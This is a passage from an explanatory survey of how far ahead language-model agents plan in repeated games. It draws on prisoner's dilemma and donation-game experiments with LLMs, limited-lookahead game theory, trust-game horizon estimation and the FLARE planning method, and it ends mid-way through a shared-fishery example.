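Gemini models mentioned the horizon more often and more explicitly than OpenAI's models, but the size of the gap is unclear because the study's figures are inconsistent. One count has Gemini mentioning it in about 95% of rationales and OpenAI's models in 76%, while the counts for the separate conditions give totals of about 70% and 58%. At δ = 0.25, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 rationales. OpenAI's models mentioned it in three, but the sample for that condition has only ten rationales.

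Mentioning the horizon had no consistent effect on whether the models cooperated. In the matches at δ = 0.75, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the choices where it mentioned the horizon and 81.6% of those where it didn't. OpenAI's models cooperated slightly more often when they mentioned it (81.8%) than when they didn't (78.4%). GPT-4o mini once noted the 75% chance that the match would end and decided to cooperate anyway, to build trust for later rounds.

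Claude 3 Haiku cited the same 10% chance of the match ending to support opposite choices. In one match against the random player, it called that chance "high" and defected for the immediate payoff. In another, it gave the chance as a reason to try to restore cooperation for the long term. The model seems to have used the horizon more to justify its moves than to choose them.

In one case, though, a number in the rationale does seem to have determined the move. At δ = 0.25, the sample contains only one rationale in which Gemini mentioned the horizon and cooperated. Gemini put the expected length of the match at four rounds instead of 1.33, apparently because it treated the 75% chance of ending as the chance of continuing. At δ = 0.75, four rounds would have been correct and cooperation reasonable. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the written reasoning steers the decision. They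 add that a model writes its rationale before its move, so the rationale helps determine the move. It is a good example, but it is one rationale out of more than three thousand.

### One game described in two ways

A model that calculates should treat two descriptions of the same game alike. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) report a comparison in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that can be used to check this. They gave six language models the instructions from an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó ran with students, down to telling each model that it was an undergraduate at UCLA. In the "dice" sessions, each match continued after each round with a stated probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the "finite" sessions, each match lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, which are the expected lengths for those probabilities.

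Each player received 65 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 100 and the other player 10. Under grim trigger, defecting therefore gains 35 once and loses 30 in every later round, so cooperation can be sustained only if δ is at least 35/65, or about 0.54. A δ of 0.5 is just below this threshold, and 0.75 is well above it. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

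| Expected rounds | Students, dice | Students, finite | Models, dice | Models, finite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 27.4 | 10.1 | 38.4 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 37.6 | 21.4 | 37.8 | 24.0 |

With δ = 0, the match always ends after one round, so the first row describes one game in two ways. The students treated the two versions almost identically, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions used dice. The models also hardly distinguished between δ = 0.5 and 0.75, although these lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the mention of a future but not to how likely it is. This agrees with Teo's finding that a Qwen model contributed more when a game had no fixed end.

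The averages hide large differences between models, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of the one-round finite games and in all of the dice games with δ = 0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 25% to 62.5%. Those two models account for nearly the whole gap in the first row. GPT-4o cooperated somewhat more in the dice version (31% against 22%), and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering), cooperated in at most 3% of choices in both versions. Each of these one-round figures is based on 32 choices per model, so a difference of a few points means little. The increases for the Claude models are much larger than that, which suggests that the wording strongly affected their choices.

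The reasoning models' results are harder to interpret. At δ = 0.75, o1 cooperated in 4.3% of choices and DeepSeek-R1 in 0.8%. Constant defection is an equilibrium at every δ, and at this one an agent would have needed about 31% confidence in its partner to do better by cooperating. The two models may have ignored the longer horizon, or taken it into account but distrusted their partners.

### When partners never meet twice

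In a large market, an agent may expect years of business without ever meeting the same partner again. A long horizon alone doesn't prevent cheating there, because a cheated partner has no later chance to retaliate. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether public gossip can replace retaliation.

The agents played a donation game. In each round, one agent (the donor) could give up 1 unit so that its partner received 5, or refuse. The two were never paired again, and the donor's next turn was as a recipient. Nine agents played 36 rounds, one for each possible pair. In games with gossip, the recipient also published a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent could read the full log.

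When the number of rounds is known, backward induction rules out giving, with or without gossip. When the game is open-ended and there is no gossip, refusing is again the only equilibrium because a refusal has no later consequences. With gossip, giving can also be an equilibrium in the open-ended game if agents give only to those whom nobody has ever reported for refusing. A gift costs 1 now and keeps the donor eligible to receive 5 in the next round. Giving is therefore worthwhile when 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2, where δ is the discount factor that Zhu and colleagues stated to the models. Universal refusal remains an equilibrium, for example if everyone ignores the messages.

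Without gossip, the four reasoning models never donated, whether the interaction had a fixed or open end. The table shows the percentage of donors that gave when gossip was available.

| Model | Fixed end | Open, δ = 0.1 | Open, δ = 0.5 | Open, δ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 1 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 4 | 36 | 69 |
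| Kimi K2 | 0 | 52 | 65 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0 | 27 | 90 | 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54 | 24 | 1 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 50 | 62 | 60 |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as reasoning models and the others as chat models. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini match the theory closely. They almost never gave under a fixed end or at δ = 0.1, and gave very often at 0.5 and 0.99. GPT-4o mini nearly always gave, even where giving made no sense for a self-interested agent. It had also cooperated in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros. Several of the middle-range figures are uncertain. Each is an average of five runs, and the standard error for Qwen3 at δ = 0.99 is 24 percentage points.

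The open-ended games also stopped after 36 rounds, so only the announcement differed between the two kinds of game. This was a fair test of planning, because an agent can act only on what it knows about the horizon. But the announcement was slightly inconsistent, since nine agents can't play forever without some pair meeting again.

A more serious weakness is that the prompts gave the models part of the method. Zhu and colleagues told each agent that it was rational, self-interested and far-sighted. They also recommended backward induction for finite games and, for infinite ones, the one-shot deviation principle, which means checking whether an agent would gain by departing from its plan just once. When they repeated the δ = 0.99 condition without the hints about equilibrium, DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini still gave every time, Qwen3 still gave in 69% of cases, and Kimi K2's rate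 of giving fell from 73% to 46%. They report no similar check at δ = 0.1 or 0.5, where the hints were most likely to matter.

### Calculation or association

The three studies bear on Teo's question of whether models calculate or just repeat what they learned about each kind of game from their training text. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is among the most written-about games, so models could well be repeating what they learned.

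The best evidence of calculation is what DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote in thinking mode at δ = 0.5, where it put the value of giving at about 2 and the value of refusing at about −0.333. The first number is exact for an agent that gives whenever it is the donor and receives 5 in between, since −1 + 2.5 − 0.25 + 0.625 and so on adds up to 2. The second is the value for an agent that refuses once and then keeps giving although nobody gives to it. Never giving again would bring 0, so the model did not find the best alternative. Still, it is very unlikely to have arrived at −0.333 by recalling that long relationships favor cooperation. It applied the one-shot deviation principle almost literally, as the prompt recommended.

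The case for association rests on Zheng and colleagues, whose models as a group cooperated more when the instructions mentioned dice, even at δ = 0, and cooperated no more at δ = 0.75 than at 0.5. Neither result makes sense for a model that compares payoffs. Claude 3 Haiku's contradictory readings of a 10% chance also suggest association. Payne and Alloui-Cros answer this kind of argument by saying that a model can't have memorized matches against opponents it has never met, and that models trained on the same literature play in very different styles. The first point is weak because tit-for-tat works against new opponents without any knowledge of them. The second shows that the models differ in disposition, which their developers' fine-tuning could cause without the models calculating anything.

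Some behavior fits a mixture of calculation and recall. In the rationale where Gemini miscounted the expected rounds, it estimated the match length and then recommended tit-for-tat in textbook terms, as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving". A model that does this calculates whether the future is long or short and takes the rest from memory. It would behave sensibly at δ = 0.9 and 0.25 but unreliably near the threshold. However, o4-mini doesn't fit this pattern. It donated in 97% of cases at δ = 0.5 in the donation game, where a crude rule would have classed the expected two rounds as short. The safest reading is that some reasoning models can do the calculation when a prompt points them to it, and that the chat models in these studies mostly followed fixed habits.

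None of the three studies tested δ close enough to a threshold to show whether agents calculate or react only to the stated chance of another round. In the donation game, the values on either side of the 0.2 threshold were 0.1 and 0.5, which a model could tell apart as "low" and "not low". A better test would keep δ fixed and move the threshold. In the weekly swap, raising the payoff for mutual cheating from 1 to 2 halves the loss per later Friday and lifts the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3. At δ = 0.6, an agent that calculates could cooperate in the original game but should stop in the altered one. An agent that reacts only to the stated chance would play both games the same way.

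The difference between the two kinds of agent would show when the manufacturers' relationship weakens. At δ = 0.98, both kinds have reason to send sound parts. Suppose one firm then finds a cheaper supplier and tells its agent that next Friday's swap has a 30% chance of going ahead. An agent that acts on habit may carry on as before, while one that calculates would find that cheating now yields 5, against an expected 4.3 from steady cooperation. The firm probably meant the message only as information for stock planning. If it wants its agent to deal honestly until the end, it has to say so in the prompt, because the payoffs no longer favor honesty.

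## Agents that look only a few steps ahead

The thresholds for cooperation in open-ended relationships are calculated for an agent that weighs every later round by the chance that it happens. An agent with limited computing time may instead examine only the next k rounds, take the first step of the best plan it finds, and then plan again from its new position. This is called a rolling horizon because the window keeps the same length and moves forward one round at a time.

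An agent with a rolling horizon of two Fridays always plans for one more Friday after the current one, so it never reaches the end of its plan. Under a contract for two Fridays, by contrast, nothing follows the second Friday.

### Two steps against tit-for-tat

Suppose the other firm's agent plays tit-for-tat and has received sound parts so far. An agent with k = 1 compares 5 with 3 and sends rejects. An agent with k = 2 compares four plans.

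| This Friday | Next Friday | Payoffs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound parts | Sound parts | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| Sound parts | Rejects | 3 + 5 | 8 |
| Rejects | Sound parts | 5 + 0 | 5 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 5 + 1 | 6 |

The agent's best plan is to cooperate now and cheat next week, so it sends sound parts. A week later, its partner is still cooperating and the planning window has moved forward a week, so the table is the same. The agent sends sound parts again and postpones cheating for another week. It therefore cooperates indefinitely, although every plan it makes ends with sending defective parts.

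Looking two steps ahead is enough to make cooperating now worthwhile in any prisoner's dilemma. By cooperating, the agent gives up the difference between the cheater's payoff and the mutual-cooperation payoff (here 5 − 3 = 2). Its payoff next week then rises from the mutual-cheating payoff to the cheater's payoff (here from 1 to 5, a gain of 4). The gain is always larger than the loss because mutual cooperation always has a higher payoff than mutual cheating.

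The second step also helps after a mistake. If a packing error sends out one bad crate, a partner playing tit-for-tat sends rejects the following Friday. An agent with k = 1 then prefers 1 to 0 and sends rejects too, and both firms get 1 a week from then on. An agent with k = 2 sees that accepting 0 now gives it a cooperating partner next week, for a planned total of 5 against 2, so it sends sound parts and cooperation resumes. Against grim trigger, cooperation cannot resume, and both agents would cheat for good.

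If the agent knows which round is last, that round eventually falls within its planning window. Under the ten-Friday contract, an agent with k = 2 still sends sound parts on the ninth Friday, planning to cheat on the tenth. On the tenth, only one payoff remains, so this time it carries out the plan. The last-round defection that Affonso found in Gemini 3 Pro therefore requires very little foresight.

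### What the agent believes about its partner

These totals depend on the agent's belief that its partner plays tit-for-tat. If it believed that the partner would always send sound parts, or always cheat, its best plan would be to cheat every week.

The further ahead an agent looks, the less confident it needs to be in its partner to cooperate. Suppose it believes that its partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always cheats. If the agent plans over k rounds, cooperating now is the better choice when p is at least 1/(2k − 1), which is 33% at k = 2, 20% at k = 3 and about 5% at k = 10.

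This benefit disappears if the agent assumes that its partner is also a planner and looks no further than the end of the same window. Backward induction within the window then leads the agent to cheat now, whatever the value of k. An agent that looks fifty weeks ahead could cheat on the first Friday, while one that looks two weeks ahead and believes its partner plays tit-for-tat cooperates for years. Predicting an agent's conduct from its look-ahead depth therefore also requires knowing how it models its partner.

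### Plans that the agent never carries out

Every week, the k = 2 agent expects to cheat the next week, but it never does. Economists call this time inconsistency. Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, argues that such a pattern is unlikely to last, because a player who repeatedly faces the same situation will notice that it doesn't follow its plans.

His remedy is an equilibrium that he had introduced earlier, in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995). Two players take turns to move, and each can predict only a fixed number of coming moves. In equilibrium, each player picks the action with the best average payoff over its own window and correctly predicts the moves within it. The predictions cover the player's own later moves as well as the opponent's, and they must be correct even about what would follow actions that the player decides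 against. Such equilibria always exist, they repeat in cycles, and giving the players better memory doesn't change which ones are possible.

The second condition is demanding for a player with limited abilities. *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) shows how players could come to satisfy it during a single long game. Each player starts with a finite set of forecasting rules and usually acts on the one it finds most plausible. A rule becomes less plausible when it predicts the wrong moves. Players also make occasional mistakes, from which they learn what follows actions they would otherwise never take. As the mistakes become rarer, the players almost surely end up in a limited-forecast equilibrium.

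In the weekly swap, correct self-prediction makes no difference at δ = 0.98. An agent with k = 2 that expects to cooperate next week values sending sound parts at 3 + 0.98 × 3 = 5.94. Cheating now is worth only 5, because the agent will repair the damage next Friday and receive 0.

At δ = 0.6 the two kinds of planner behave differently. The naive planner still intends to cheat next week, so it values cooperating now at 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6 and cheating now at 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.6, and it cooperates every week. A planner that expected to cooperate next week would value cooperating now at only 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8 and would prefer to cheat for 5. This second planner's predictions become correct only if it alternates between cheating one Friday and making amends the next. An agent that weighs the whole future alternates in the same way against tit-for-tat whenever δ is between 1/4 and 2/3.

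In this case, short and mistaken foresight makes cooperation easier to sustain. The naive planner cooperates steadily and earns an expected 7.5 over the life of the arrangement, while the far-sighted agent alternates and earns 7.8. The partner gets 7.5 with the naive planner and about 4.7 with the far-sighted agent.

### What lies past the edge of the window

So far, the agent has ignored everything beyond its window. Jehiel's *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (2001) instead assumes that players predict the next few rounds correctly, but that their assessment of what they will earn afterwards depends on a randomly varying "state of mind". In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these players can end up cooperating in every round, but not defecting in every round.

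The second half of that result is the surprising one, since constant defection is always an equilibrium for perfectly rational players. One possible explanation is that a rational player in that equilibrium is certain that cooperating will bring no later benefit, while a player with only a vague and changing idea of the distant future is not. Its view of the future may sometimes be favorable enough to make one cooperative move seem worthwhile, and a single such move can break up a path of pure defection.

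Heller (2015), in *Three steps ahead*, objects to Jehiel's assumption because the random value doesn't depend on what has already happened in the game. Under that assumption, a player that sees one step ahead usually defects even against an opponent who rewards cooperation and punishes cheating, because its cheating today doesn't affect the value it puts on the future. Heller finds this counterintuitive and cites experiments in which people cooperate until the last few rounds of a finite game. He assumes instead that a player that can't yet see the end treats the game as open-ended and values its current standing accordingly.

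In the weekly swap with a grim-trigger partner and δ = 0.98, an agent that examines only the current round (k = 1) cheats, but it cooperates if it also estimates the value of later rounds. It expects 49 more Fridays after the present one, and it estimates that each will be worth 3 if it has been honest and 1 if it hasn't. Sending sound parts is therefore worth 3 + 147, and cheating is worth 5 + 49. Chess programs use the same technique when they search a limited number of moves and then score the resulting position.

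### Seeing the end one round or three rounds ahead

In Heller's own model, a player's foresight is how early it learns when the game will end. Two players play a long prisoner's dilemma of random length. Some players learn of the end only in time for the last round, and others learn one, two or more rounds earlier. Each player has a probability p of finding out its opponent's foresight. Heller asks which mixture of players would survive if the more successful types became more common.

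His answer is that players who see one round ahead can coexist with players who see three. While the end is out of sight, both follow a rule called "pavlov", defecting only if the two players made different choices in the previous round. As long as both follow it, they cooperate. One-step players defect in the last round. Three-step players defect in the last two rounds, or the last three if they have recognized another three-step player.

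This example shows why neither type eliminates the other. Suppose each player gets 5 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and when only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that p is one half and there is no penalty for foresight. Heller's formula then gives equal numbers of both types. The table shows each type's total points in the third-to-last and second-to-last rounds, the only rounds in which the two types play differently.

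| Player | Against a one-step player | Against a three-step player | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees one step | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Sees two steps | 11 | 3.5 | 7.25 |
| Sees three steps | 11 | 4 | 7.5 |

The three-step player gains by cheating the one-step player a round early. The one-step player gains because an opponent that recognizes it as short-sighted can safely cooperate for one more round. A two-step player has neither advantage in full. Players that see four or more rounds ahead do no better than those that see three, because their best strategy is to wait until three rounds remain. They do worse if any payoff is deducted for foresight.

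With these payoffs, the mixture of players who see one step ahead and players who see three is stable only if p lies between about 0.31 and 0.8. Below that range, short-sighted players are recognized too rarely to benefit, and above it players compete to defect earlier and earlier. Other populations are also stable, including one in which everybody sees one step ahead and always defects. But the mixture is the only stable population in which players start by cooperating, provided that the payoff from mutual cooperation is more than three times the payoff from mutual defection. If players could freely misstate their foresight, all of them would defect in every round, so an agent's own claim to be short-sighted gives its partner little reason to trust it.

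The owner of a deployed agent controls how early it learns that a business relationship will end. A firm that plans to drop a supplier in June can tell its purchasing agent in March or on the last Friday before the change. If the firm waits, and the supplier knows that the agent always learns late, the supplier has less reason to expect the agent to cheat in the spring.

In Heller's model, a player either learns its opponent's foresight at the start or doesn't. In *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022), players revise their beliefs about their opponents' foresight as they play. The model covers finite games in which each player sees every earlier move but can look only a certain number of stages ahead, and is uncertain how far its opponents can look. Rampal proves that an equilibrium always exists and finds that short-sighted players in it follow simple rules for their beliefs and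 actions.

He applies the model to alternating-offer bargaining and to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. By backward induction, the first player should take at once, but people in experiments often pass. Limited foresight may explain this, because a player who can't see the last turn doesn't know that somebody will take the larger share there. Even a player who does see it may pass if they believe their opponent doesn't.

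### Exploiting an agent with a short look-ahead

An opponent who knows how far ahead an agent looks can delay the harm until just after that point. Suppose one supplier charges 10 a month for a year. A second charges 7 a month for the first two months and 13 a month for the other ten, and the contract allows no early exit. An agent that looks two months ahead compares 14 with 20 and signs with the second supplier. Over the year it pays 144 instead of 120. The agent would have to look five months ahead to see that the second supplier is more expensive, unless it had some estimate of what each contract would cost after the months it looks at.

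In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) study such exploitation in games where players hide information from each other, as in poker. A fully rational player commits to a strategy first. Its opponent looks k moves ahead, scores each position at the edge of that window, and picks the action with the best expected score. As in the rolling-horizon example, the opponent may abandon its plan partway through, when it can see further.

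In tests on two small poker games, the opponent scored each position by its true expected value in an equilibrium of the full game, so the scores were as good as they could reasonably be made. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards and one round of betting, a rational first player could still exploit an opponent that looked only one move ahead. An opponent that looked two moves ahead did as well as a fully rational player. However, a counterexample proves that even perfect scores don't guarantee this result.

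They then added random errors to the scores and averaged at least 1,000 runs for each setting. In Kuhn poker, the rational player's winnings rose steadily as the errors grew, at both depths. In the larger game, looking two moves ahead was much better than looking one move ahead when the errors were small. When the errors were large and also affected the final payoffs, the difference almost disappeared.

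Finding the best way to exploit an opponent that looks only a few steps ahead is often hard. It is easy if the opponent looks one move ahead, has no uncertainty about earlier moves, and doesn't break ties in the exploiter's favor. If any of these conditions fails, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as games grow. Kroer and Sandholm's program solved games with 55 and 199 positions within seconds but failed to solve one with 1,935 positions in two hours. The exploiter must also know how its opponent scores positions, and if it guesses wrong, the opponent may exploit it in turn. Perfect exploitation is therefore unlikely in real negotiations, but a supplier can exploit a short-sighted buyer with a two-month discount without finding the perfect strategy.

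### Look-ahead in markets

In the poker experiments, only one player had a limited look-ahead. In *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018) study games in which all players search k moves ahead. Each player assumes that the next player to move looks k − 1 steps ahead, the one after that k − 2, and so on. They measure success by the total benefit to society and use k = 1 as the baseline.

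One of their cases is a market in which two firms take turns choosing how much to produce. Suppose the price is 120 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two myopic firms settle at 40 units each. A firm with k = 2 expects its rival to cut back next turn if it produces more now, so it expands. If both firms reason this way, each produces 45. Each firm predicts every time that its rival will cut back to 37.5 units, but the rival is making the same calculation and stays at 45. These forecasts would fail Jehiel's test of correctness.

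The outcome is good for buyers and bad for the firms. Output rises by 12.5%, and total surplus, the combined gains of buyers and sellers, rises by about 5.5%. Mirrokni and colleagues find that k = 2 is the best depth for society, and that firms looking further ahead still produce over 10% more than myopic ones. They also show that when one firm looks further ahead than the other, it can become a market leader to which the other adjusts. Applying their rule to the numbers above gives the following results.

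| Look-ahead depth of firms A and B | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 40 and 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 2 and 1 | 48 and 36 | 36 | 1,728 | 1,296 |
| 2 and 2 | 45 and 45 | 30 | 1,350 | 1,350 |

The choice of look-ahead depth is itself a prisoner's dilemma here. A firm earns more with k = 2 than with k = 1, whatever depth the other firm's agent has, but both firms earn less when both use k = 2 than when both use k = 1.

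The results are different in the auctions that search engines use to sell advertising, where each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. Myopic bidding can put the wrong advertisers in the best positions, and the loss has no upper limit. If bidders have k = 2 and assume the next move will be the one that harms them most, every equilibrium gives the best positions to the advertisers who value clicks most.

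If they assume instead that the next bidder to move is chosen at random, some advertisers can still end up in the wrong positions. In one example from Mirrokni and colleagues, the advertiser with the highest value per click gets only the third of four positions, which loses about 2.5% of the total value of the clicks. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the loss in such equilibria can never exceed a fixed proportion of the total value.

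Looking further ahead can also make outcomes much worse. In one class of resource-sharing games, myopic players always achieve at least a fixed share of the best possible total, but with k = 2 the result can be arbitrarily bad. Given the contrast with the auctions, it is unsafe to recommend a longer look-ahead for agents in general.

### When the player who sees further loses

In those resource-sharing games, the loss falls on society as a whole. Jehiel's 2003 review describes a case in which the player who looks further ahead bears the loss. He gives only payoffs, but they fit a buyer and a supplier who take turns acting. The first number in each cell is the buyer's payoff and the second is the supplier's.

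| | Supplier sends good parts | Supplier sends poor parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Buyer places a large order** | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **Buyer places a small order** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The supplier considers the current period and the next. If the buyer is myopic, it responds to poor parts with a small order, because that earns it 2 instead of 1. The supplier expects this. Sending poor parts would earn the supplier 6 now and 2 in the next period, while sending good parts earns it 5 in both, so it keeps sending good parts. The buyer earns 3 in every period.

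A buyer with perfect foresight doesn't cut its order after one poor delivery, because it knows that the next will be good whatever it does. A small order would bring payoffs of 2 and then 1, while another large order brings 1 and then 3. The supplier takes advantage by alternating between good and poor parts, which lowers the buyer's average payoff from 3 to 2 and raises the supplier's from 5 to 5.5. The myopic buyer did better because the supplier could predict that it would respond to a poor delivery by ordering less.

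Deeper search can also lead to worse choices even when the opponent doesn't react to it. In 1980 the computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found game models in which a program chose worse moves when it searched more deeply. This can happen because working backward from estimated scores introduces errors of its own. Jehiel explains that deeper search helps only if the estimates at the new depth are sufficiently more accurate than those at the shallower depth.

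Looking further ahead is safer in some games. In a two-player zero-sum game against an opponent with perfect foresight, a player with perfect foresight does at least as well as a short-sighted one. Espinosa-Avila and Hernández-Quiroz (2013), in *Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game*, argue that looking further also helps in games like dominoes, where the options shrink with every move until a player can see all the way to the end. They illustrate this with a six-tile game in which the first player looks one move ahead, plays her heaviest tile and misses a sequence of moves that could have won. They argue from the structure of the game and offer no general proof.

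Neither exception covers the two parts manufacturers, because their swaps can leave both firms better off or both worse off, and there is always another Friday to plan for.

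## How far ahead language models look, and how training affects it

Researchers have to infer a language model's planning horizon from its choices. The theory of limited look-ahead takes an agent's depth k as given, but language models have no setting for k. What a model writes about the future is also weak evidence of how far it planned, as Claude 3 Haiku's contradictory rationales showed.

### Estimating a horizon from play

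*Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018) presents a method for estimating how far ahead people plan in a "trust game". Two players play ten rounds, and both know the rules. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns as much as she likes. If the investor sends all 20 and the trustee returns half of the resulting 60, each ends the round with 30. If she returns nothing, she has 60 and the investor has 0.

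A trustee's behavior over ten rounds is more informative than one generous repayment, which a fair-minded trustee and a calculating one might both make. In the simulations of Hula and colleagues, a fairly selfish trustee who plans far ahead returns more than an even split at first, which attracts larger investments, and keeps more for herself later. A trustee with a short horizon starts exploiting the investor too early and never builds much trust.

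The method's model gives each player three hidden traits. The first is guilt, a number for how much the player dislikes ending a round ahead of the partner. The second is how many layers deep the player reasons about what the partner thinks. The third is the planning horizon, which can be 0, 2 or 7 rounds beyond the current one (k = 1, 3 or 8 counting the current round). Three horizons are enough because planning one to three rounds ahead leads to similar play, as does planning four to nine.

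For any combination of traits, the model calculates what each possible move is worth to the player, given the game so far, and converts these values into probabilities. A move worth 3 units more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. To estimate a real player's horizon, Hula and colleagues take the ten moves the player made, multiply the probabilities the model assigned to them, and repeat this for every combination of traits. They then choose the combination with the largest product, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. Calculating the values is hard because the number of possible continuations grows very quickly with the horizon. Earlier work on this game had looked no more than two rounds ahead. Hula and colleagues reached seven by sampling continuations instead of examining all of them.

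Hula and colleagues checked the method by simulating players with known traits and then trying to recover those traits from the moves. Guilt was easy to recover. The largest error was in the planning horizons of investors who planned seven rounds ahead but faced a trustee who planned only two. The method often classified these investors as two-round planners, because planning further gains nothing against an impulsive partner, so the two types play alike. They add that a real investor might stop planning so far ahead after meeting such a trustee, in which case the short estimate would be correct.

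In data from 195 pairs of human players, the model assigned an average probability of about 31% to the moves people made, compared with 20% for random guessing among five moves. The investors were all healthy volunteers, but their estimated horizons were shorter when the trustee had borderline personality disorder or a lower socioeconomic status than when the trustee was an anonymous healthy stranger. An estimated horizon therefore describes the pair of players as much as the individual investor.

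Testers can struggle to infer a language model's planning horizon from its behavior. GPT-5 Nano's steady defection, for example, could come from a very short horizon or a very long one. To measure an agent's horizon, a tester needs several scripted partners, at least one of which must reward patience.

A simulated game shows why planning horizon should be measured separately from how deeply an agent reasons about its partner. The investor reasoned more deeply about the trustee than he did about her, but she planned only two rounds ahead while he planned seven, and she lost out to him for almost the whole game.

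### Is step-by-step reasoning a form of short-sightedness?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning gives language-model agents a short planning horizon. They say an agent reasoning this way picks whichever next action looks best by some local score, such as how plausible it seems. This approach, which they call a greedy policy, works for short tasks but fails when an early action has consequences that appear only much later.

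There is a proof that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly, and that keeping several candidate plans (beam search) doesn't help if the same local score ranks them. Looking one step beyond the current one (k = 2) is enough to solve a class of tasks that defeats every greedy policy.

They also work out how much an agent can lose when it looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps. If R is the largest reward that any one step can bring, there are tasks in which the agent earns at least

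R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

less than the best possible plan. The brackets mean rounding down.

The proof builds such a task from blocks of k + 1 steps. At the start of each block, the agent chooses between two paths. Neither gives any reward for the first k steps, and then only one gives a reward, R. The agent can see only k steps ahead, so the paths look equal, and a misleading local score leads it to choose the worse one. One step later the agent can see the reward, but it can no longer switch paths.

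In a 52-step task, a myopic agent (k = 1) can miss 25 rewards of size R in this way, an agent with k = 3 can miss 12, and one with k = 10 can miss four. The formula reaches zero only at k = 51.

This is a worst case because every reward in the proof lies just outside the agent's view. In the weekly swap, a partner that plays tit-for-tat responds the following Friday, so k = 2 is enough. A contract with a price increase hidden until the third month is closer to the tasks in the proof.

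To see whether real agents behave this way, Wang and colleagues had them answer questions by following links through a network of facts. Each network contained at least one path to the right answer, so an agent could fail only by choosing the wrong links. The accuracy figures below are averages over four models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and two agent designs, on three sets of questions. A "trap" is a first step that scores well locally but leads away from the answer. All figures are percentages.

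| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step at a time | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search, 8 candidates | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Looking 2 steps ahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8 | 29.7 |

Beam search improved accuracy but chose traps more often than the one-step method did. The first step mattered most. All the methods performed equally well when Wang and colleagues forced them to start with a correct step, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap.

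The proposed remedy, FLARE, simulates 16 possible futures, up to three steps deep, before each action. A language model scores each future as a whole, and the software passes the scores back to the first actions that led there. The agent takes only the best first action and then plans again, an approach called a rolling horizon. With FLARE, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, outperformed GPT-4o in five of six comparisons in which GPT-4o chose one step at a time. In the sixth, it was 0.1 points behind.

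These results make a good case for looking ahead, but they don't establish that reasoning models can't do it. Wang and colleagues define a reasoning-based agent as one that maximizes a local score, so their proofs apply to real models only insofar as those models do the same. A model with room to write at length can look ahead in its text, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did in the donation game when it estimated the value of giving over all later rounds. The models in these experiments are also several generations old.

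One result in the FLARE paper suggests that training can substitute for explicit search. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a standard agent completed 61.3% of tasks, and the same agent with FLARE's search completed 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without search. The test used 200 tasks, so the difference between the last two is less than one task.

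FLARE also needs to predict what follows each action. The software supplies the outcome in a network of facts, but in a negotiation the outcome depends on the other agent, so simulated futures are only as accurate as the agent's guess about how its partner will respond.

### The shared fishery

In a shared fishery, an agent's forecast has to include what its partners will do. Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish and five fishers each decide how much to catch every month. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each fisher takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so the group can repeat this catch indefinitely.

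If four fishers take 10 tons each, the fifth can take the 60 that they leave. That empties the lake, and nobody catches anything again. If another month follows with probability δ, restraint is at least as good when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 60,

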